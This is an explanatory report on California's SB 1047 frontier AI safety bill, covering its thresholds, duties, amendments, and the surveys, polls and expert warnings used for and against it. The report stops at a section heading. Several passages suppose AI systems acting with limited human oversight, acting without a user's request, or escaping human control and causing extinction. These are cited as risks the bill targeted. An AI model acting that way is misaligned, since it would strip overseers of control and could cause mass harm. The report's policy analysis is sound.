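# Risk estimates and the charge of speculation in California's fight over SB 1047

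## The bill, its supporters and opponents, and the harms it covered

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on AI safety. It would have required developers of frontier models (the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) to take reasonable care against a short list of disasters, such as attacks with biological weapons or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both houses of the legislature passed it in late August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. A year later the state enacted SB 53, a narrower law based on disclosure.

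No AI model had caused a disaster of this kind when the legislature took up the bill. The bill targeted models that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), described as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Supporters therefore had to argue from expert warnings, surveys and early signs. Many opponents replied with the speculative-harm objection, that a law should not rest on harms nobody had observed or demonstrated. Other opponents accepted that the risk existed but disliked the bill's remedy.

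### From outline to veto

SB 1047 grew out of SB 294, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, put forward in September 2023. SB 294 was an "intent bill", a text that cannot yet move through the normal legislative process and serves mainly to draw comment. It already contained much of the later bill. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, described a requirement that developers test the most advanced models for safety risks and tell the state what they would do if they found any. The outline also included liability for foreseeable harm, identity checks on large cloud customers, and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and smaller developers.

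In the release, Wiener's office also argued for acting early, writing that AI was "too important for us to wait to react until risks have already been realized". Wiener compared it with social media, which had spread before anyone set up guardrails. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts added that regulators usually act after the harm, and that doing so with advanced AI would be "unacceptably dangerous". The evidence in the release was weaker than these claims suggested. It cited "early signs" that future language models could make biological and chemical weapons easier to misuse, models that wrote working attack code, and a paper on phishing messages that legislators would mistake for letters from constituents.

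Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside organization that promotes it and often helps draft it, and SB 1047 had three. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit led by Dan Hendrycks. Encode Justice is a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy. Economic Security California Action backed the bill out of concern about corporate power, and its director, Teri Olle, talked about holding "Big Tech accountable" more than about dangerous AI.

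Trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill from early on. Venture capital firms and startup founders fought it as a threat to small companies. Several of the large AI developers it would have regulated also opposed it. Some academic researchers and open-source developers feared that it would discourage companies from releasing models for anyone to download. Late in the session, Democratic members of Congress from California joined the opposition.

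The bill met little delay in the legislature. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* records a 5–0 committee vote on 16 May, in which the committee's two Republicans voted neither for nor against. The full Senate passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May. It then went through the Assembly's committees, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists amended versions dated 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. The Assembly voted on 28 August.

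Published accounts disagree about the Assembly vote. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gave it as 49–15. This report uses the official roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), which has 48 ayes and 16 noes. Both counts total 64, so they differ by one member counted on the other side. According to the journal, fourteen members recorded their votes after the roll had closed, seven for and seven against. Without them the count was 41–9, and 41 is exactly the majority a bill needs in the 80-seat Assembly. Seven of the sixteen noes came from Democrats and two Republicans voted aye, so party explains only part of the result.

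The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes on 29 August. Senator Scott Wiener's office reported the vote as 29–9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, while Kris Yotam's wiki entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, gives it as 30–9. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September.

### Which models the bill covered

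The final text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied only to "covered models". Training a covered model had to take more than 10^26 operations (single steps of computer arithmetic, such as one multiplication), and that computing had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training started, as reasonably assessed by the developer. Salaries and data did not count toward the $100 million.

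The bill defined a large computing cluster as one with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of the theoretical maximum.

The two conditions together imply a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. Once cloud computing became cheaper than that, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million, and the law would not cover the resulting model, whatever it could do. From 2027 a state agency could reset the number of operations, but only the legislature could change the $100 million minimum, apart from adjustments for inflation.

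The bill set separate thresholds for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. A model fine-tuned below those thresholds was generally a "covered model derivative", as was an unmodified copy. The original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives, too, did not pose unreasonable risks. This duty was especially uncomfortable for a company that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which let anyone run or alter the model), because strangers would be making the derivatives.

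Legislators liked using computing power and spending as proxies for danger because both are easy to measure before a model exists. But a cheap model built for biology could be riskier than an expensive one that writes advertising copy.

### The four critical harms

The duties all referred to "critical harm", which had to be something that a covered model or a derivative caused or "materially enabled". The final text listed four kinds:

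1. The creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
2. Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it.
3. Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence.
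4. Other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The definitions put no number on "mass casualties". The fourth item is open-ended, but its requirement of comparable severity would have excluded ordinary complaints about AI, such as biased hiring software or a defamatory chatbot.

Three exclusions narrowed the list of harms. The most important excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources without the model. This is a test of marginal risk, the danger that a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information. A developer would not have been answerable for an attack because its chatbot repeated a textbook account of nerve agents. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) shows that the first drafts set a similar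 limit by counting only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The drafters had therefore tried to rule out what some critics said the bill would do, which was punish developers for information anyone could find on the internet. A court would still have had to decide what "reasonably" accessible means. The other two exclusions covered harms from a model combined with other software, if the model had contributed nothing material, and harms with no link to the developer's creation, storage, use or release of a model.

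### What a developer had to do

Before training began, a developer had to put protections in place against theft, misuse and tampering with the model, including by well-resourced attackers. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy under its control. This duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, and the Assembly committee assured open-source developers that their models would contain no hidden kill switch.

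The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, now usually called a safety framework, explaining how it tests for severe risks and what it will do about them. The protocol had to describe the testing procedure in detail, address the possibility that someone would modify the model after training, and state the conditions for a shutdown. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was following it. Senior staff would be responsible for compliance. The company had to review the protocol every year and publish a copy, redacting only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and the Attorney General could ask for the unredacted version.

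Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, testing and legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer had to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and, as far as reasonably possible, to make the model's actions traceable to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

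From 1 January 2026, each developer would hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The chief technology officer or a more senior executive would sign an annual statement of compliance for the Attorney General. Developers would also have to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them. An event would count as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no one had been harmed. Examples included the theft of a model's weights and a model acting without a user's request.

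Employees could take concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and the company could not stop them or retaliate. The protection extended to contractors and unpaid advisers working on these risks. It applied even if the model was too small to be a covered model or the company was breaking no law, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies also had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and report back each month on what they had done about them.

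The bill gave enforcement to the Attorney General, who could sue for damages, court orders and civil penalties. The largest penalties applied only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the threshold. The bill also required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to cut them off.

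### How the legal standard softened

The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee considered on 2 April 2024 was much harsher. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably rule out the model having a hazardous capability, or coming close to having one, even after outside experts had modified it. The developer certified this finding under penalty of perjury. A company that could not make the determination could still train the model, unless an unreasonable risk remained, but it had to meet the full set of requirements for safeguards, tests and annual certifications. Developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, yet an executive certifying the determination would have had to swear that hazardous capabilities could reasonably be ruled out.

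By the Assembly committee's hearing on 18 June, the bill required the protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The standard now depended on how much risk a model posed rather than what it could do, but the developer still had to vouch for an outcome.

The August amendments replaced this with "reasonable care", a standard from negligence law that concerns conduct. The Senate Judiciary Committee had already pointed out that California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries that result from a lack of ordinary care. A developer that tested thoroughly, followed a sound protocol and still missed something could have defended itself. A court would have considered the quality of the protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, and how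 the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. The last factor would have let a lax industry lower the standard for everyone in it, though the bill made none of the four conclusive.

Other parts changed along with the standard:

| | April 2024 | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance; no cost floor | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | The same, with a new $10 million floor for fine-tuning |
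| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | The same division, under a five-member board | No division; reports go to the Attorney General, and a nine-member board approves regulations |
| Outside check | Accredited third parties may certify good practice | Certificate from an accredited auditor before release, from 2028 | Annual independent audit from 2026, with no certificate |
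| Company's own declaration | Certification under penalty of perjury | Annual certification of compliance | Signed statement of compliance |

The most important change was the loss of the Frontier Model Division, which would have issued safety guidance, accredited auditors and charged developers fees to fund itself. Without it, California would have had no specialist regulator reading the protocols as they came in. The final text also lacks the June version's requirement that developers publish uniform prices for access to their models, and its express power for the Attorney General to seek deletion of a model and its weights. The final text was stricter in one respect, because audits would have started two years sooner.

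Objections to the bill from April or June may concern its perjury provision or the new agency it proposed, neither of which was in the text that Newsom vetoed.

### Catastrophe and extinction

People on both sides often used the same name for different dangers. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large loss of life or property. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects that some people might survive. Every existential risk is catastrophic, but most catastrophes that people can name would not destroy civilization.

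SB 1047 was a bill about catastrophic harm. Its definition of critical harm would have covered a cyberattack on the power grid that caused $500 million of damage and killed nobody. Extinction does not appear in that definition or in the legislature's findings, which mention weapons of mass destruction and cyber-offensive capabilities. A legislator could have supported the whole bill while believing that AI could not cause human extinction.

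The talk around the bill was less careful. The Assembly committee's analysis opens with an open letter in which current and former AI company employees warn of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction", then recommends the bill as a strong framework for oversight in response to that danger. Later on the same page, the committee describes the bill as banning the release of models in extreme cases, where they pose an unreasonable risk of "mass casualties or massive economic damages". Wiener's press releases on the floor votes mentioned only the harms of cyberattacks, weapons and automated crime.

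The confusion made it easy for the two sides to argue about different harms. An expert's estimate of the chance of extinction is weak evidence about whether a model will help someone shut down a water system within a few years, and dismissing extinction as science fiction does not show that the water system is safe. Past cyberattacks have known costs, and testers can measure how much a model helps with one, but nobody can observe an extinction in advance, so estimates of its likelihood rest on theory and personal judgement.

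## Surveys of AI researchers and voters

With no AI disaster on record, supporters of SB 1047 used surveys to show that AI researchers took the danger seriously, and polls to show that voters wanted the bill. The researcher figures came first, when Senator Scott Wiener announced the bill in February 2024. His office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, cited "one recent survey" of AI researchers. According to the release, 70 percent of them thought safety should have a higher priority in AI research, and 73 percent had "substantial" or "extreme" concern that AI would fall into the hands of dangerous groups. His office repeated both figures after the final Senate vote in August, and again in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, after the veto.

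None of the three releases names the survey, but both numbers match results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), published a month before the bill appeared. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the lead author, had already publicly supported Wiener's earlier outline, SB 294. Dan Hendrycks, whose organization's advocacy arm co-sponsored SB 1047, helped with the research, according to the paper. Hendrycks and Yoshua Bengio, one of the bill's best-known scientific backers, are both on the paper's list of participants. Two people among 2,778 could not have noticeably changed the results, but the survey came from people close to one side of the argument.

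The same researchers had also estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Wiener's office left those answers out of all three releases.

### The survey behind the two figures

Grace and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading AI journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of about 21,800 researchers and sent invitations in October 2023. Of these, 1,607 bounced, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people replied, a response rate of 15 percent. Each participant was paid $50 or had an equivalent donation made, because a pilot had shown that payment increased responses. Most participants saw only a random part of the questionnaire, so the 70 percent figure is based on 1,329 people and the 73 percent figure on 1,345.

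The first figure came from a question about how much society should prioritize AI safety research, compared with how much it does now, and the question did not mention legislation. The questionnaire defined AI safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. Its examples ranged from making models easier to interpret to studying long-term existential risks, and half of the respondents also saw an example about biased decisions. A researcher who worried about unfair hiring software but dismissed the risk of extinction could therefore have answered "more".

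The second figure, 73 percent, comes from a question about how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. It is for the scenario in which AI "lets dangerous groups make powerful tools (e.g. engineered viruses)". Wiener's office paraphrased this as AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups, which sounds more like theft. The paraphrase made the evidence look less relevant than it was, because the original wording was closer to the bill, whose first critical harm was a biological or similar weapon. But two scenarios that SB 1047 did not address ranked higher, the spread of false information (86 percent) and the manipulation of public opinion (79 percent). Grace and colleagues also point out that "concern" mixes two judgments, since a respondent may find a scenario likely, or unlikely but disastrous. The 73 percent figure is therefore not a probability estimate.

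Opponents could have quoted the same survey. About 55 percent of the researchers who answered a question about people's concerns over future AI risks thought these came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Asked about global progress in AI over the next five years, 38 percent of respondents preferred that it be faster and 35 percent that it be slower. And 68 percent thought that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people were more likely to be good for humanity than bad.

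### The extinction answers

All participants received a general question in which they had to assume that such machines would exist one day and divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each participant also received one of three direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to the usual definition of existential risk.

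| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming machines that outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

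The mean is higher than the median, or middle answer, in every row because a minority gave very large numbers. On the general question, one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25 percent chance. A campaigner could truthfully quote the second row as 5 percent or 16 percent, but the answers were so scattered that neither number describes a typical view well.

The estimates in the second and third rows are inconsistent. If people lose control of advanced AI and go extinct as a result, then AI advances have caused their extinction, so the event in the third row cannot be more probable than the one in the second. Yet respondents who were asked the narrower question gave higher estimates. Each question went to a different group, but respondents were assigned at random, and the gap of about three percentage points between the means is larger than chance alone would usually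 produce. Perhaps naming a way for the catastrophe to happen made it easier to imagine.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but the risk estimates did not rise. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of researchers giving it at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. The median stayed at 5 percent, where it had been in 2016.

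### How much weight the answers can bear

The survey is good evidence of the range of opinion among AI researchers. The 38 percent in the first row of the table represents more than a thousand published researchers who put at least a 10 percent chance on an outcome as bad as extinction, so serious concern was not limited to a few eccentrics. The field also had no settled view. Even among researchers who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

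The 85 percent who did not reply are harder to account for. If all of them would have answered below 10 percent, the share of researchers giving 10 percent or more would drop from 38 to about 6 percent, though there is no reason to expect anything that extreme. The invitations described the topic vaguely to avoid attracting mainly worried people, and 95 percent of those who responded finished the questionnaire. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in the peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (October 2025) that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. These checks make a large distortion less likely, but the more worried members of any one group may still have been more likely to respond.

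The wording of the questions changed the forecasts by more than sampling could explain. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every *task* better than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116, even though the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw example odds of rare events gave estimates lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers and might be less affected, but Grace and colleagues warn that their participants have no known skill at forecasting.

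Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that the questions invited "baseless speculation about human extinction" without giving a mechanism, and drew attention away from more urgent problems. Grace countered that it was important to know what the researchers thought. They could both be right, because a survey can show that many experts hold a belief without showing that they have good grounds for it, and the extinction questions did not ask for reasons.

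Even with better wording and more replies, the survey would have collected opinions rather than measured a frequency. The answers also do not give the risk from any one model or year. Nothing in the survey supports spreading a 5 percent risk evenly over a century, which would give about one chance in 2,000 each year, and a respondent might have placed all of the danger in the 2090s. SB 1047 would have applied to the next few models from a handful of companies, but the extinction questions were not about those models.

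### Other surveys, and where they stood by 2026

The peer-reviewed paper lists several estimates from other groups of experts, who gave different numbers partly because they answered different questions. In a 2019 survey of researchers from two of the same conferences, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent. In 2022, 36 percent of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64 percent disagreed. In a forecasting study from the same year, AI experts gave a median probability of 3 percent that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100, while "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting competitions, gave 0.38 percent.

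The superforecasters' estimate of the risk was about one-eighth of the AI experts' estimate. It is hard to say which group deserves more trust, because the superforecasters had earned their reputations on questions that resolve within a year or two, and AI experts may overrate the power of their own subject. A legislator who accepted the lower estimate would still have faced a risk of about 1 in 260.

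The survey's answers were two years old by the time the peer-reviewed version came out, and the models its respondents had known were well out of date, but researchers still used it as the standard for comparison. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of its question to the audience of a talk at Harvard University. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, and the mean was 50.5 percent. Among the AI researchers, the median had been 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. The paper attributes the gap mainly to differences between the groups and the questions, and to two years of progress in AI. People who choose to attend a talk on existential risk are probably more worried about it than most, which creates the same problem as non-response, in a much stronger form.

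*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many of the AI experts in its sample were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. They may have underrated the risk because they did not know the arguments, or the people who study those arguments full time may be the ones who already found them convincing. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

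### Personal estimates in the fight over the bill

Individuals also give their own probability estimates, often under the half-joking name "p(doom)". The same 2025 paper reports estimates ranging from 99 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. The paper appeared about five months after the veto and did not use either figure to argue for or against SB 1047.

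Supporters who used such a number to argue for the bill are hard to find. Wiener's releases quote Bengio, who called the risks "meaningful", and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, who called them "very real". Neither gave a percentage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection adopted the words "human extinction" from an open letter without saying how likely its members thought extinction was. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote only of "the more catastrophic possibilities about which experts have raised alarms". Individual backers may well have given figures in interviews or at hearings, but Wiener made his public case for the bill without them.

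Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund tried not to base the case for the bill on extinction. He told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that people did not have to find "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios" plausible to support the bill, because AI could also help hackers take down critical infrastructure. Other supporters were less careful to avoid the subject. After the veto, the blog Astral Codex Ten, which had backed the bill, described it as a way to reduce the risk of "AI-caused existential catastrophes".

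Opponents attacked the belief that AI could cause human extinction, regardless of how likely its holders thought that was. A post on the website From the New World attributed the bill to "unscientific Doomer billionaires who believe, verbatim, in 'human extinction'", and accused them of paying the salaries of one of the bill's sponsors.

Supporters had tactical reasons to avoid giving risk estimates. A high estimate would have made them look like cranks, and a low one would have let critics reply that the disaster would probably never happen. The bill did not depend on an estimate either, since its definition of critical harm began at $500 million of damage. But Wiener's office was asking for a law against particular disasters, and the only survey figures it offered about experts measured how concerned they were and how much safety research they wanted. It could not use those figures to answer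 critics who asked how likely the disasters were.

### Polls of voters

Polls on the bill itself began in May 2024 with David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The memo names no client, but Economic Security Project Action, which co-sponsored SB 1047, promoted the survey's result as evidence for the bill in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The group paid for a national poll in September, with wording almost identical to that of the May survey, and published the questions in *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024).

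The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, campaigned as well as polled, and argues that politicians must "act aggressively" to regulate the next phases of AI. Its first poll on the bill was *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), in July. In September it agreed on the wording of a new poll with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center research fellow who opposed the bill, and published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. Only one poll, by the firm Bold Decision, found a plurality against the bill. Rosenblatt (2024) presented it in August in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. That memo does not name a client, though Astral Codex Ten attributed the poll to the bill's opponents.

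| Poll | Dates (2024) and sample | Dangers in the question | Case against the bill in the question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | 18–22 May, 800 likely California voters | Disrupted financial system, power grid shut down, biological weapons | None | 77% | Not given |
| AI Policy Institute | 9 July, 1,000 Californians | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Lost innovation, red tape, fear mongering, harm to small and open-source developers | 59% | 20% |
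| Rosenblatt | 9–12 August, 1,005 likely California voters | None | State control of AI development, fines on startups, companies and jobs leaving | 28% | 46% |
| Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September, 1,136 registered voters nationwide | The same as in May | None | 78% | 12% |
| AI Policy Institute, with Dean Ball | 13–14 September, 1,018 likely California voters | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Concentration of power, harm to open-source AI | 62% | 25% |

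Support was just under 80 percent when voters read only about the dangers, around 60 percent when they read both sides, and 28 percent when they read only the objections. The polls also differed in their samples and answer options, so the table is not a controlled experiment, but two polls taken days apart come close to one. The AI Policy Institute ran another poll of California voters on 4 and 5 August and reported in *Poll* that 65 percent were in favor and 25 percent against. Bold Decision began its interviews four days later and found 28 percent in favor. A change in opinion on a fairly technical bill can't explain a 37-point drop in a week.

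The wording that the sponsors promoted avoided the main dispute. In it, companies would test their systems and, if the tests showed that a system could be used to cause catastrophic harm, would have to add reasonable safeguards. A voter who thought the tests would never show this could still agree, since no safeguards would then be required. The 77 percent result therefore shows that people wanted companies to act on dangerous test results, but it doesn't show that they expected such results.

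The headline figure of 80 percent, from September, was even weaker evidence. It came from a second question, which asked whether Governor Newsom should sign or reject the bill and offered no "not sure" option, though 10 percent had chosen that option on the first question. The respondents were also voters from across the country, most of whom would never vote in an election for California governor. Fortune (2024) still mentioned the poll in its report on the veto, putting support at nearly 80 percent.

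Bold Decision's question matched the bill much less closely. Voters first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs in five years. They then read that SB 1047 could cost small startups "tens of millions of dollars" in penalties for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats". Few small startups could afford to train a model above the bill's $100 million threshold, and the question did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or any other harm the bill was meant to prevent. Even so, only 46 percent opposed the bill, and 26 percent were neutral. It is harder to dismiss the finding that 51 percent wanted the federal government to set AI safety policy, against 25 percent who preferred the states, because that question was more neutral.

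The poll with agreed wording is the best of the group because a critic of the bill helped write the questions. It also came closest to testing whether the public shared the objection that the harms were speculative. One question presented the supporters' arguments and those of opponents, who argued that AI laws should focus on current harms, that the federal government should handle long-term risks, and that the bill could concentrate power in the industry. Voters sided with the supporters by 54 to 28 percent. The margin narrowed to 48 to 33 percent when the question listed prominent people and groups on each side. Because the question combined three objections, it is impossible to tell how many of the 28 percent cared about current harms in particular.

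Support was also less firm than the main results suggest. In the July poll, 59 percent supported the bill, but only 52 percent wanted Newsom to sign it and 47 percent wanted their own representatives to vote for it. Across the three questions, the share who were not sure rose from 22 to 34 to 38 percent, while opposition fell. Many of the unsure respondents probably had no view on the bill until a pollster described it. More voters favored safety measures for advanced models (74 percent) than a new Frontier Model Division to oversee them (53 percent). The legislature removed the division the following month, although 56 percent of voters in the August poll had wanted to keep it.

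Wiener's office described the polling as showing "overwhelming, bipartisan support" and did not mention the Bold Decision result. It was fair to call the support bipartisan, since Republicans favored the bill by 44 to 33 percent in July and 53 percent of them supported it under the agreed wording. But support was overwhelming only in the polls that left out the opponents' case. The office also said that tech workers were even more likely than the general public to support the bill. *New Poll*, the AI Policy Institute's release for the July survey, reported 64 percent support among voters who worked in the industry, five points more than among all respondents. The margin of error was 5.2 points for the full sample and would have been larger for tech workers alone, so the poll could not show that they were more supportive than the general public.

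Pollsters continued to measure support for California's AI laws after the veto. In June 2026 the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, published a poll of Jay Obernolte's congressional district. Obernolte was promoting a federal bill that would override state AI laws. The group reported that 56 percent of respondents opposed his efforts to "weaken" California's laws on catastrophic risk. Few people would use the word "weaken" to describe something they supported.

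## Warnings from scientists and AI company staff

Wiener's office had no survey figures on how likely the disasters the bill was meant to prevent were, so supporters relied on warnings from famous scientists and AI company staff. They mainly cited four public documents. Two of them, a 2023 statement about extinction and a June 2024 letter from AI company staff, did not mention SB 1047. The other two, from August and September 2024, asked California's leaders to make it law.

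### The 2023 extinction statement

The earliest of the four, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (30 May 2023), was one sentence long. Its signers said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. In the New York Times article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among them. Hinton and Bengio headed the list. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, as did people from other fields, such as the climate scientist Alan Robock and Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament official.

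The signers did not say how likely extinction was, how it might happen or when. Someone could have signed whether they put the risk at one in a thousand or one in two. The Center for AI Safety wanted only to make the worst risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously. A short text suited that aim because every added detail would have meant fewer signatures.

The warning also concerned future systems. The center's Dan Hendrycks said at the time that nobody was blaming GPT-4 or ChatGPT for such dangers, Cheddar reported. He compared the signers to nuclear scientists in the 1930s, who urged caution before anyone had built a bomb.

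### How two committees used the warnings

Ten months later the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the sentence in its analysis of SB 1047. The committee also cited an open letter from March 2023, in which Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and others asked AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It reminded senators that the legislature had endorsed the Asilomar Principles in 2018. AI researchers and others drew up these guidelines in 2017, and the committee emphasized the one that calls AI's risks "potentially catastrophic or existential".

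The committee relied most on the warnings when it answered the Chamber of Progress, which had called the threats "imagined" and without basis in reality. The committee wrote that this contradicted the "very clear public proclamations" of industry leaders and leading academics. It repeated the line about extinction and quoted Hinton and Bengio in favor of the bill. To rebut the claim that the fears had no basis, the committee cited people who shared them but not the evidence that had convinced those people.

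Hinton also said that forty years earlier nobody, "including myself", would have predicted how far AI would progress. He meant this as a reason to take the risks seriously, and in this case the experts had expected too little. But his admission also shows that the people who know the technology best have been poor at forecasting it. Researchers in earlier decades had erred in the other direction, promising much more than they delivered.

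The companies' own actions gave the committee a better argument. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their systems before release for biosecurity, cybersecurity and other risks. Altman had told a US Senate subcommittee that it was "vital" for companies to follow safety requirements that included such tests. A promise to the White House is easy to make and earns goodwill. Even so, it is hard to call these risks imaginary when the companies that would have to test for them have agreed that they should.

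In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection copied most of the Senate committee's passage on the warnings, with credit, so the two analyses gave legislators only one review of expert opinion. The Assembly committee added an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), at the top of its analysis. It took its description of the bill as a response to possible human extinction from that letter.

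Thirteen people signed that letter, dated 4 June 2024. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter. The committee dated it two days too early and attributed it only to OpenAI staff.

The signers listed risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to extinction, but said nothing about how likely extinction was beyond the word "potentially." They cited acknowledgments by companies, governments and other experts as evidence that the risks were serious, and disclosed nothing they had seen at work. They objected mainly to secrecy. AI companies, they wrote, knew a great deal about their systems' abilities and the strength of their safeguards, but had only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. Confidentiality agreements kept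 employees quiet, and ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet regulated. The signers asked the companies for four commitments, including an anonymous way to raise concerns and an end to retaliation.

All this gave the committee a good reason to support the bill's whistleblower protections, which covered more than illegal conduct. It gave little reason to believe the warnings of extinction, since the signers had taken that part of their case from others. Far beyond the first two pages of its analysis, the committee sounded much calmer. It judged that GPT-4 causing a critical harm was "possible, but unlikely", and acknowledged that models of the size the bill covered "may end up being completely harmless".

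### Two letters for the bill and an article

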